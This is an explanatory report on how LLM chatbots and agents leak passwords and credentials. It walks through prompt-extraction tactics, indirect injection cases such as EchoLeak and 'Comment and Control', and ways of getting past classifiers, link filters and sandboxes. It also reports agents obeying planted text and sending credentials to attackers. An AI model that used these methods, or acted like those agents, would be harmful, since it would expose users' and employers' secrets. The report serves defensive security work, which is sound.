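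False claims of authority work when a defender assumes that the model can recognise an administrator. The chatbot's owner may even write an exception for administrators into the system prompt. The login system has already established who the employee is, but the model has only the text of the claim, which anyone can type. In one of Zheng's tests, the attacking program posed as a developer who studied AI assistants, offered help with some code, then said that other models had already shared their guidelines. GPT-5.2-codex, which had resisted a single plain question, complied on the second message.

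With role play, the attacker asks the model to write the lines of a character who has not been told to keep a secret. This exploits the defender's assumption that the rule will apply to everything the model writes, including fiction. One of the most popular attacks in Tensor Trust had the model play a talking door with a new access code. Serpa and colleagues cite a study of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT in which role play was the most common weakness, just ahead of prompt extraction, which worked on 92.2 per cent of them.

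Attackers can ask the model to disguise the secret or split it up, for example by writing it backwards, in code, in a poem or a few characters at a time. This defeats a filter that searches the model's answers for the exact password. Zhang and colleagues had models translate their instructions into languages such as Finnish and Japanese, which share few words with English, so that an English filter would be less likely to match them.

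Translation may also work by leading a model to treat the request as a translation job, with the secret as part of the text to translate. In Serpa's tests on hundreds of models, 170 of 300 successful extractions involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. Disguise cannot explain this result, because the secret was a random string of letters and digits, which is the same in French, and the researchers counted only exact copies. However, they tried translation first, so its total includes any models that would have revealed the secret just as easily under another method.

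Fairoze and colleagues used a more elaborately disguised prompt against a personal assistant whose context contained a nine-digit US Social Security number. The prompt made the assistant express each digit as a number of punctuation marks. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the first digit in 68 of 70 trials and the other eight in 52 of those 68. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they recovered the first digit in 62 of 70 trials and the other eight in 29. Neither model revealed the number when the researchers simply asked for it.

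An attacker may also work out a secret from answers that never contain it. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN and the chatbot will say whether a guess is too high. Each truthful answer can halve the number of candidates, so 14 answers are enough to find one PIN among 10,000. In general, a secret with m possible values takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ yes-or-no answers. A password of 16 random letters and digits takes 96, which is feasible, whereas guessing the whole password outright is not. Serpa's system prompt forbade models to confirm or deny guesses, presumably to prevent this kind of attack.

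Even a model that refuses all such questions can leak. Fairoze and colleagues told eight models to protect a random number and then gave them harmless tasks, such as listing other numbers of the same length. Most of the models avoided the protected number, so it was missing from their lists more often than chance would allow. The researchers measured this avoidance as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

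where N is the number of digits and P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model lists. A model that never prints the number scores 1, and one that prints it as often as any other scores 0. The researchers then trained a small model on thousands of such answers to work backwards to the number.

It recovered two-digit numbers perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 per cent of four-digit numbers from Opus. For eight-digit numbers, its best result was 41 per cent of individual digits, against 10 per cent by chance. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. Firmer secrecy instructions could increase leakage. On Opus, accuracy per digit rose from 5 per cent with a terse instruction to 64 per cent with a long and emphatic one. Gemini leaked heavily whatever the wording.

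This attack is a real danger for PINs but a small one for good passwords. The attacker has to know the secret's length and train a decoder for that particular model, and recovery was already less successful at eight digits. Fairoze and colleagues did not test long secrets that mix letters, digits and symbols. They suggest training models so that their answers do not vary with the secret, but they see a way to do this only when the set of possible secrets is small and well defined.

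Confidential facts, such as a planned round of redundancies mentioned in a system prompt, may leak more easily than random passwords because they have a theme that a model can write towards or away from. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without hinting at it. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given that word. It was right up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although the word itself never appeared. When the researchers told the writers to avoid anything associated with the word, most steered so far away from it that the second model did worse than chance, and reversing its answers recovered much of the signal.

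Gradual approaches spread the request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. They exploit the fact that many filters judge each message on its own. The attacker might start with general questions about how the chatbot connects to other systems, and build on each answer. In Zheng's tests, models available only through their makers' services took 4.8 turns on average, and amateur modifications of open models took 1.3. The better-defended models took more work, but the researchers report extracting something from every one.

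### A password with several guards

A company could respond by adding more defences. The largest test of that idea also uses a game, Gandalf, in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Lakera, which sells security for AI systems, runs the game. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned players to different models and versions of the game in October and November 2024, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 people.

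Players first faced a chatbot with no defences, then one with a short secrecy instruction. Those who got through faced three stronger defences in random order: a check for certain strings in the question or answer, a second call to the model to judge whether the player was acting suspiciously, and a much longer secrecy instruction. The final level combined all three.

Between 2.9 and 6.4 per cent of the players who attempted the final level beat it, depending on what the chatbot was for. Those who attempted it were a select group, since each had already beaten the three defences separately, and the models are now old. Still, even the lower rate is a risk for a company with one administrator password, because a single success exposes it. If 100 people of that ability tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

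With the longer secrecy instruction, the models also gave noticeably shorter answers to ordinary questions, even when they did not refuse them. Staff would have a worse chatbot, and the password would still be stored in the wrong place.

### Tests on the models of 2026

Newer models resist extraction better, but how much better depends heavily on the test. Zheng and colleagues tested how well telling a model to keep its system prompt secret works. They wrote system prompts for four models and scored how closely the attacker's version matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score was 0.719 with no protection and 0.676 with an order not to reveal the prompt, a reduction of only 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the order than without it. A long instruction describing the known attack techniques brought the average down to 0.587.

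These scores overstate the danger to a password, because most of what Zheng and colleagues recovered was paraphrase, and a paraphrased password is useless. Their claim to have extracted prompts from all 41 commercial models also calls for some caution. They judged success mostly by whether repeated answers agreed, and 68 per cent of the recovered prompts contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles. A model with no hidden prompt might describe itself just as consistently. The checks against known prompts are more convincing. For instance, the prompt they extracted from part of Claude Code closely matched the text others had found by reverse-engineering the program.

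*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests conditions closer to the chatbot's, with secrets that include a password and attackers that adapt over several turns. Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 21 scenarios. The attackers won 11 per cent of 945 contests, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same overall record as defenders. Longer runs of two scenarios revealed differences that do not appear in the overall results.

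| Defender | Leaked a secret from the session | Accepted a false claim of authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Testing Opus only with impostors, or Gemini only for leaks, would have led a company to conclude wrongly that the model was safe. In one contest, Opus refused a direct request for a credential but later printed the protected password in a technical explanation. It seems to have failed to connect the explanation with the rule protecting the password, rather than decided to trust the attacker.

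Serpa and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering all 363 text-to-text models available through OpenRouter on 6 October 2026. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and detailed instructions to protect it, which explicitly ruled out poems, riddles and translations. A researcher steered the attacking program, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for most of the campaign. In about five and a half hours without human steering, the program extracted the code from 59 models on which earlier methods had failed.

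The researchers extracted the code from 296 models in total. Another 17 were unusable for the test, so the attack worked on about 86 per cent of the models that answered. Nothing the researchers tried worked on the remaining 50, though a different attack might.

A model counted after a single successful attack, so the figure does not measure how often attacks succeed. The catalogue also includes many cheap models and models built for role play, which a company would be unlikely to choose for its IT desk, although several versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 failed too. Serpa and colleagues point out that their code had no meaning, and that models might be less likely to reveal something labelled as a credit card number. However, Opus printed a password, which suggests that labelling a secret as sensitive is not enough to protect it.

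If the staff chatbot runs on a good 2026 model, it will probably refuse an employee who makes one basic request for a secret. An employee who spends an afternoon trying different wordings, or a program that automates the attempts, has a reasonable chance of extracting it, and the company cannot tell in advance which wording will work.

### OWASP's advice on system prompts

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, issued practical advice on this risk before most of these tests. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords, keys and database connection strings should be kept in systems that the model cannot read directly. Ordinary software should decide who may do what, using rules that give the same result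 each time and that an auditor can check.

According to OWASP, the real risk comes from putting secrets such as passwords in a prompt, or relying on the model to enforce limits, rather than from the leak itself. For example, if the model enforces a transfer limit of $5,000 a day, an attacker who learns the limit from a leaked prompt may be able to use that knowledge to transfer more. Attackers can discover many of a chatbot's rules anyway by using it and watching how it responds.

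Zheng and colleagues take leaked prompts more seriously than OWASP does, treating them as reconnaissance for later attacks. A leaked prompt can reveal which tools a model has and which excuses it accepts. OWASP's own examples include an attacker who reads the rules and then writes a prompt to get round them, so the two sources differ mostly in emphasis. In either case, keeping a prompt secret is an unreliable defence. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections of system prompts that strangers extracted from more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit.

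OWASP has since widened the entry. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renamed it "hidden context exposure" to cover anything in the context that users are not supposed to see. SecureFlag says this includes retrieved documents and tool descriptions, and advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. The entry ranks eighth in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, while prompt injection remains first.

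Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is still the biggest LLM risk, although relatively few incidents have been recorded. The number may be low because attackers still have easier methods, or because companies miss the attacks. A stolen password leaves an ordinary-looking chat, followed by a login that looks like the administrator's.

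The staff chatbot's owner can apply OWASP's advice by writing the system prompt as if every employee will read it, which means the password must be removed. The prompt can still say that resetting a director's account needs a second person's approval, provided that the reset tool itself can't run without that approval. If the prompt is the only thing enforcing the rule, an employee who gets the model to ignore it can have a director's account reset without the approval or the password.

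## How hidden instructions extract secrets through documents and tools

Removing the administrator's password from the system prompt stops employees from getting the staff chatbot to print it. The service-desk assistant is also exposed to strangers, who can write to it through the help address.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider could email what looks like a question about a printer, but include a few lines telling the assistant to find the wiki page with the emergency administrator password and copy the password into its reply. The outsider needs no account at the company, and the company can't block the assistant from reading strangers' emails if it uses the assistant to answer them.

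### From a planted email to a stolen password

The theft takes five steps.

1. The attacker places text where the system will read it.
2. The system retrieves the text and adds it to the context.
3. The model treats the text as an instruction.
4. The model reaches private data with the rights of its user or operator.
5. The data leaves by a channel that the attacker can watch.

All five have to succeed, so a defender who can reliably block any one of them prevents the theft.

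Attackers can usually place the instructions easily, and can hide them from people. Microsoft (2026) found attackers on GitHub hiding instructions in HTML comments, which browsers don't display but which remain in the raw text that an agent reads. A company can reduce the number of possible attackers by stripping out invisible text and accepting tickets only from staff addresses, but an attacker who has taken over an employee's mailbox can still send a ticket.

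The text then has to get into the context. A ticket gets there automatically, but a planted document has to come up in a search. Many retrieval systems turn each question and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software then fetches the passages that score highest on

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Such systems often cut long documents into passages and score each one separately, so an attacker's document comes up if its best passage scores well enough. A document that touches on twenty subjects has twenty chances. The defender can break the chain here by keeping outsiders' text out of searches about internal matters, at the cost of a less useful assistant.

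Next, the model has to follow the planted text, which it may not do. An attacker who emails another company's assistant may get no response at all, whereas an employee at the chat box can see each refusal and reword the request. The attacker can still send many emails, or buy the same product and practise on it. Training and filters make success less likely but don't rule it out.

The model must also have access to something worth stealing, so that it can act as a confused deputy for the attacker. If the service desk's search used the permissions of whoever sent the ticket, an outsider's ticket could never bring up the wiki page. This defence helps less with a personal assistant, because an employee who asks about a project is entitled to its files, and the attacker's email may be in the same context as those files.

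Finally, the attacker has to get the data out. The service desk makes this easy because it replies to whoever wrote in. The company could have a person approve replies to outside addresses, or let the assistant send only standard text to them.

An attacker who wants an action instead of data may not need the last step, which is sending data out of the company. If the assistant could also change permissions, a planted email might get it to give administrator rights to an account the attacker already controls.

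### Willison's three conditions

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

Willison assumes that the model will sometimes obey the planted text, so a team can check the three conditions on a data flow diagram without testing the model. The service-desk assistant meets all three.

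Tools that look harmless can also be dangerous in combination. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools that encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. One tool might read private files, another might fetch web pages and a third might send messages. Sometimes a single tool creates the same danger. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public issues (reports that anyone can file), open private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

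The list is weak because it describes nearly every useful assistant. An email assistant, for example, reads private mail, receives mail from strangers and sends replies. The list also covers only theft. Microsoft's advice for coding workflows uses a similar list, but its third condition includes making changes as well as sending data out, so it also covers the attack in which a planted email gets an assistant to grant administrator rights.

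Some designs remove one of the three conditions altogether, and Willison thinks people who combine their own tools have no other safe option. Vendors tend to make narrower fixes. Willison lists 14 products and features in which researchers had shown this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app, plus three more from the weeks before the article. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the researchers had used to send data out. The planted text could still reach the model, so the next researcher only had to find another route.

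### How the data gets out

Most methods of getting a secret out rely on web addresses, which can contain data. When a browser opens an address, it sends the whole address to the server, which can record it. If a model writes an address that points to the attacker's server and ends in a password, any software that opens the address sends the password to the attacker.

| Channel | How the data leaves | What sets it off |
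| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | The model's answer includes an image whose address contains the data | The chat window fetches the image when it displays the answer |
| Link | The answer includes a link whose address contains the data | The user clicks |
| Outgoing message | The agent writes the data into an email or reply | The agent sends it, perhaps after someone approves |
| Public comment or code change | The agent posts the data where the attacker can read it | The agent posts it |
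| Tool call | The agent puts the data into a request to an outside website or service | The surrounding software runs the tool |

The victim has to click the link for this kind of attack to work, but users have little reason to distrust a link in an answer from their own assistant. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, where the user could not see it. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

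Coding agents can leak secrets through public comments because posting comments is often part of their work. In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan described a technique called "Comment and Control", which affected coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. According to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, attackers could plant text in the titles, issues and comments that the agents normally read, and the agents could then expose API keys and tokens in a comment or a code change. The attacker needed no server because GitHub carried both the planted text and the stolen secrets.

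In 2025 the security firm PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with a web page containing instructions in type one pixel high. According to Willison, the instructions caused the tool to collect credentials from the user's project and send them to a malicious site through its own browser.

The same year, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a connected Gmail account and browse the web. A planted email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that contained that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might show no sign of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was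 no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims.

### EchoLeak

The most thoroughly documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can add text to the mailboxes it searches by sending an email.

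*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The attack began with one email, and the victim didn't have to open it or click on anything. Data leaked when the victim later asked Copilot a question that brought the email into Copilot's context. The researchers had to get past several safeguards.

Microsoft had trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to spot emails containing instructions for the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioned AI. Many ordinary office emails tell people to do things, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one might also have blocked many of those.

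Copilot then had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long, divided it into sections presented as guides to common subjects, such as taking leave or joining the company, and repeated the instructions in each section. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics.

The instructions made the model add the most sensitive information in its context to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. It missed the other ways allowed by Markdown, the simple formatting language that Copilot used. The researchers now had an attack that worked if the victim clicked on a link.

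The researchers wanted an attack that needed no click, so they used an image instead. Microsoft had also restricted images, which the page could load only from a list of approved sites. The list excluded the attacker's server but included many of Microsoft's own services, so the researchers looked for one that would forward a request. A service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation, but one in Teams would fetch any address for anyone. The victim's browser requested the image from Teams, which contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the secret.

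The email also included an instruction for its "recipient" never to refer to the email, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. The victim would have seen an ordinary reply, perhaps with a broken image.

Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including earlier messages in the chat and any files it had fetched. The flaw was serious, but it did not expose the whole mailbox at once. An administrator's password would leak only if the search had retrieved it for that question or it was already in the conversation. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that Copilot limits each employee to their own data. An attacker would therefore gain most by targeting someone with a lot of access, such as an administrator.

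Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, before Microsoft and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes the unusual kinds of link and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added ways to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

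The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the entry, in which Microsoft describes a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network". Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ because only Microsoft counted harm to systems beyond the flawed component and a limited ability to alter data. Both rated the risk to confidential information as high.

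Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak in a real attack. Microsoft said in its notice that no one had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Outsiders can do little to check this because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the attack hid its source. Still, Microsoft was in the best position to find signs of an attack, and no victim has come forward.

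Aim has made conflicting statements about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says customers could set Copilot to ignore outside emails. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped the attack at the retrieval step. Aim sells protection against this type of attack, so it benefits more from the claim that no setting could have prevented it.

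Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind on an AI application, while Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are reasonable. The three conditions and the trick with web addresses were familiar, but earlier demonstrations, unlike EchoLeak, mostly needed a user to click a link or direct the chatbot to a malicious page.

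Reddy and Gujral analysed which defences would have stopped which steps, but they did not reproduce the attack. They expect labels on outside text to make the model less likely to follow it, but not to stop data from leaving. Strict limits on which addresses the chat window may contact would stop that. But Microsoft already had such limits, and they failed because one approved service would fetch any address. Anyone who writes a list of approved sites has to know what each site can be made to do.

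Copilot remained vulnerable after EchoLeak's route for sending data out was closed. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice dated 4 June, describes another command injection that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from the product.

### Credentials and coding agents in 2026

While EchoLeak's discoverers sought any sensitive data, several demonstrations in 2026 targeted credentials specifically, mostly through coding agents, which often run on machines that hold many credentials.

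Microsoft's researchers examined the version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub. Software projects use GitHub to run automatic jobs, such as testing new code or sorting bug reports. Each job runs on a temporary machine and often gets its credentials through environment variables. If an agent does the job, a stranger's bug report can enter its context while it runs on a machine with live credentials.

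Anthropic had anticipated part of the danger and ran the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine, from which it had removed the credentials. But the agent's tool for reading files worked outside the sandbox, and Linux keeps a program's environment variables, which included the project's Anthropic API key, in a file. In Microsoft's laboratory test, planted text got the agent to open that file and obtain the key. Any other credentials given to the job might have leaked the same way.

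Two more safeguards failed in the test. A model will often refuse to print something it recognises as a key, and GitHub blanks out strings that look like keys. The planted text described the task as a compliance check and told the model to leave off the first characters of the key, which identify it as one. The attacker could then add them back. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking access to such files. The test used a job that people without editing rights could start, so projects that restrict who can start their jobs were at less risk.

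In June, the security firm Tenet Security described a technique it called "agentjacking". Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that it could make coding agents run code of the attacker's choice. This would be worse than an agent leaking the files it reads, since code running on a developer's machine can usually access any credential the developer can.

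The July case concerned Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service in which companies store code and track work. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that instructions hidden there can make a coding agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. Underhill describes a possible attack, not a known theft. What an attacker could get would depend on whose agent read the text, and an administrator's agent would expose the most.

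Such an attack could also be hard to investigate afterwards. Defra, the UK's environment department, has assessed the MCP server that connects agents to Azure DevOps. Its *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* warns that the logs record everything the agent does under the human user's name. An investigator would see a developer opening permitted files, and might reasonably suspect the developer first.

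### AI browsers

An AI browser can click, type and read pages for its user, including on sites where the user is already logged in. It can reach private pages on those sites without a password because the browser already holds the session token.

In June 2026, researchers at the security firm LayerX tested six AI browsers and browser add-ons, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. They built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the page directed it to copy text from the user's private GitHub repository. All six agents copied the login credentials stored there and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as a breach of its rules.

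Mascellino (2026) explains in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that this demonstration used a harmless file. The demonstration showed that the attack could work on all six products, but not how often it would. The victim's agent would also have to visit the malicious page. LayerX warned that a real attacker could send the agent to any site where the user was logged in. For an administrator, that might include the console that controls everyone else's accounts.

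According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic attempted a fix that did not work, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading anything from a logged-in account. This would stop the attack before the model reads private data, but only if users read the request before approving it.

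An attacker may not need planted text. Manifold Security found in July that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, and it did not check whether the click was real. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that another extension could fake the click with six lines of code, and that the assistant read the data silently if the user had let it act without asking. Because this misuse involves no prompt injection, better training against planted instructions would not have prevented it. A mailbox is also a good place to look for credentials, because many services let people reset a forgotten password by email.

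### Evidence of real attackers

Researchers produced nearly all of these cases, and they usually tell the vendor and wait for a fix. The clearest evidence here of real attackers trying indirect injection comes from Microsoft, which began studying Claude Code after noticing attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors.

In one attempt, someone filed a request for what looked like a routine feature in a copy of a well-known documentation project. The agent that automatically handled such requests could search files, read them and propose changes. It followed the steps planted in the request and added an invisible image tag to a page. If anyone had accepted the change, the page would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and stolen their session tokens. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which instructions worked before trying them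 elsewhere.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Developing a tool does not mean that anyone has stolen an administrator's password with it. Still, the small number of known thefts is not very reassuring, because tools let people without much skill repeat an attack that once took a research team months.

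The best-known real theft involving AI tools on developers' machines used no hidden instructions. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, using a stolen token that let them publish under the project's name. They had stolen the token through ordinary command injection, with no model involved, by exploiting an automatic GitHub job that pasted the title of a proposed change into a command.

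Developers who installed the bad versions ran the attackers' malware, which collected GitHub tokens, private keys and other credentials. The malware also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission checks switched off and prompted it to search the machine for files likely to hold secrets. The malware then uploaded what it gathered to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

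The malware could already run commands on the machine, so it did not need to trick a model through a document, and filtering the documents that an agent reads would not have stopped it. It used the AI tools as search software, perhaps because a request in plain English is harder for antivirus programs to recognise than a fixed list of file names. Removing the malicious versions did not make the stolen credentials safe, so victims had to replace them. Nx's maintainers also changed how they publish, so that a stolen long-lived token would no longer be enough to release a new version.

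## Listing and ranking the threats

The service-desk assistant could reveal a password from the wiki, reset the wrong account, follow instructions in a stranger's email or send its prompts to a provider that a thief is watching. A company that lists threats as they occur to people will probably include the ones in the news and miss some duller ones, so threat modellers use checklists. They also score the threats to decide which to deal with first, because a company can't deal with them all at once.

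### STRIDE on the service desk

The best-known checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, which has been in use for more than 25 years. A team checks each element of its data flow diagram against six types of threat.

| Category | What it means | A threat to the service desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Someone forges the finance director's address on an email asking for a password reset |
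| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone adds hidden instructions to the wiki page about lockouts |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The log records every reset under the service account's name, so nobody can tell whose ticket caused it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who should not have it | The assistant copies the emergency administrator password from the wiki into a reply |
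| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of long tickets use up the budget for model calls, and employees who are locked out get no answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | An ordinary employee's ticket makes the assistant reset an administrator's account and send the employee the new password |

A real attack often falls into several of these categories. Planting instructions on the wiki page is tampering, and if those instructions make the assistant reveal a password, the attack is also information disclosure. Prompt injection is not a separate category because attackers can use it to cause most of the six types of threat.

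Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), at Hamburg University of Technology and a German company, consider STRIDE insufficient for the risks of generative AI, so they test newer methods in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. Their verdict seems slightly harsh, since every threat in the table fits a STRIDE category. STRIDE's real weakness is that it depends on what the team using it already knows. The category "information disclosure" reminds people to ask whether the assistant could leak something, but they still need to know that a model can print whatever is in its context and that a ticket can contain instructions.

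Analysts miss threats in ordinary software too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato and others, who found STRIDE fairly slow to apply and prone to false negatives, or missed threats. They also cite Mbaka and others, who found that written descriptions of a system and its threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether an analysis is complete. In the staff chatbot, for example, the pasted password would probably not appear on a diagram, but it might well come up if somebody described how the resets worked.

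### Checklists and catalogues made for AI

Several newer aids supply some of the missing knowledge, though they vary in how much they cover and how much work they leave to the team.

| Aid | What it adds | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (August 2026) | Ten common risks, with examples and defences | Where in a particular system each risk arises |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications (December 2025) | Risks from tools, memory and messages between agents | Much of what can go wrong when a model only answers questions |
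| MITRE ATLAS | A detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques, with real cases | Steps for assessing a system |
| STRIDE-AI (2026) | An AI version of each STRIDE category, with risk scores | A prompt to look for secrets in the context |
| ASTRIDE | A seventh category for attacks on agents, and automatic analysis of diagrams | Anything that nobody drew |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system to search for threats | The four-question structure |
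| PHANTOM-B | Eight short reminders about language models | Defences, and threats to the rest of the system |

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its LLM list on 3 August. Practitioners' votes had decided earlier rankings. For this edition, according to ReversingLabs, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one unusual year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

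Practitioners voted prompt injection the top threat, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard, so that few clean examples reach public databases. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working. That may be right, but the attacks may also be rare or go unnoticed, and a company would have little reason to report to a public database that an employee had got a password out of its own chatbot.

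Misinformation, which means false or misleading output, showed the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. It can occur without an attacker. For example, the service desk could confuse two employees with the same name and reset the wrong one's password.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP traces it to three causes: a tool that does more than the job needs, an account with more rights than the job needs, and no requirement for a person to approve the result. The service desk could have all three. Most tickets come from ordinary staff, so a service account that can also reset administrators' passwords is an example of excessive rights.

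Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. This could be a real drawback for an agent that maintains software, but it is a weak objection for the service desk, where blocking the reset tool from administrator accounts would not stop anyone from finding or fixing a fault.

OWASP has a separate list for agents. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The service desk needs both lists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches most of its ten entries to incidents, including EchoLeak for the hijacking of an agent's goal. One entry covers leaked credentials that let agents operate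 far beyond their intended scope. Another covers confident explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions, a risk that is easy to overlook if the company relies on a person to approve each administrator reset.

ATLAS is much more detailed. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary systems. ATLAS is organised into tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as obtaining credentials, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. MITRE's *Updates* lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques as of September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November 2025, and mentions further additions in February 2026. A threat model that copied the catalogue once and was never updated would soon be out of date.

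Some of the new techniques came from the security firm Zenity, which has worked with MITRE on attacks against agents. They include collecting credentials from documents that a retrieval system can search, and taking them from an agent's configuration. The service desk is exposed to the first through its wiki, and would be exposed to the second if the model had a tool for reading files.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. The grade "feasible", for instance, means that researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting. The grades help a team rank threats, since it might reasonably deal with a technique that criminals already use before one that has worked only in a laboratory.

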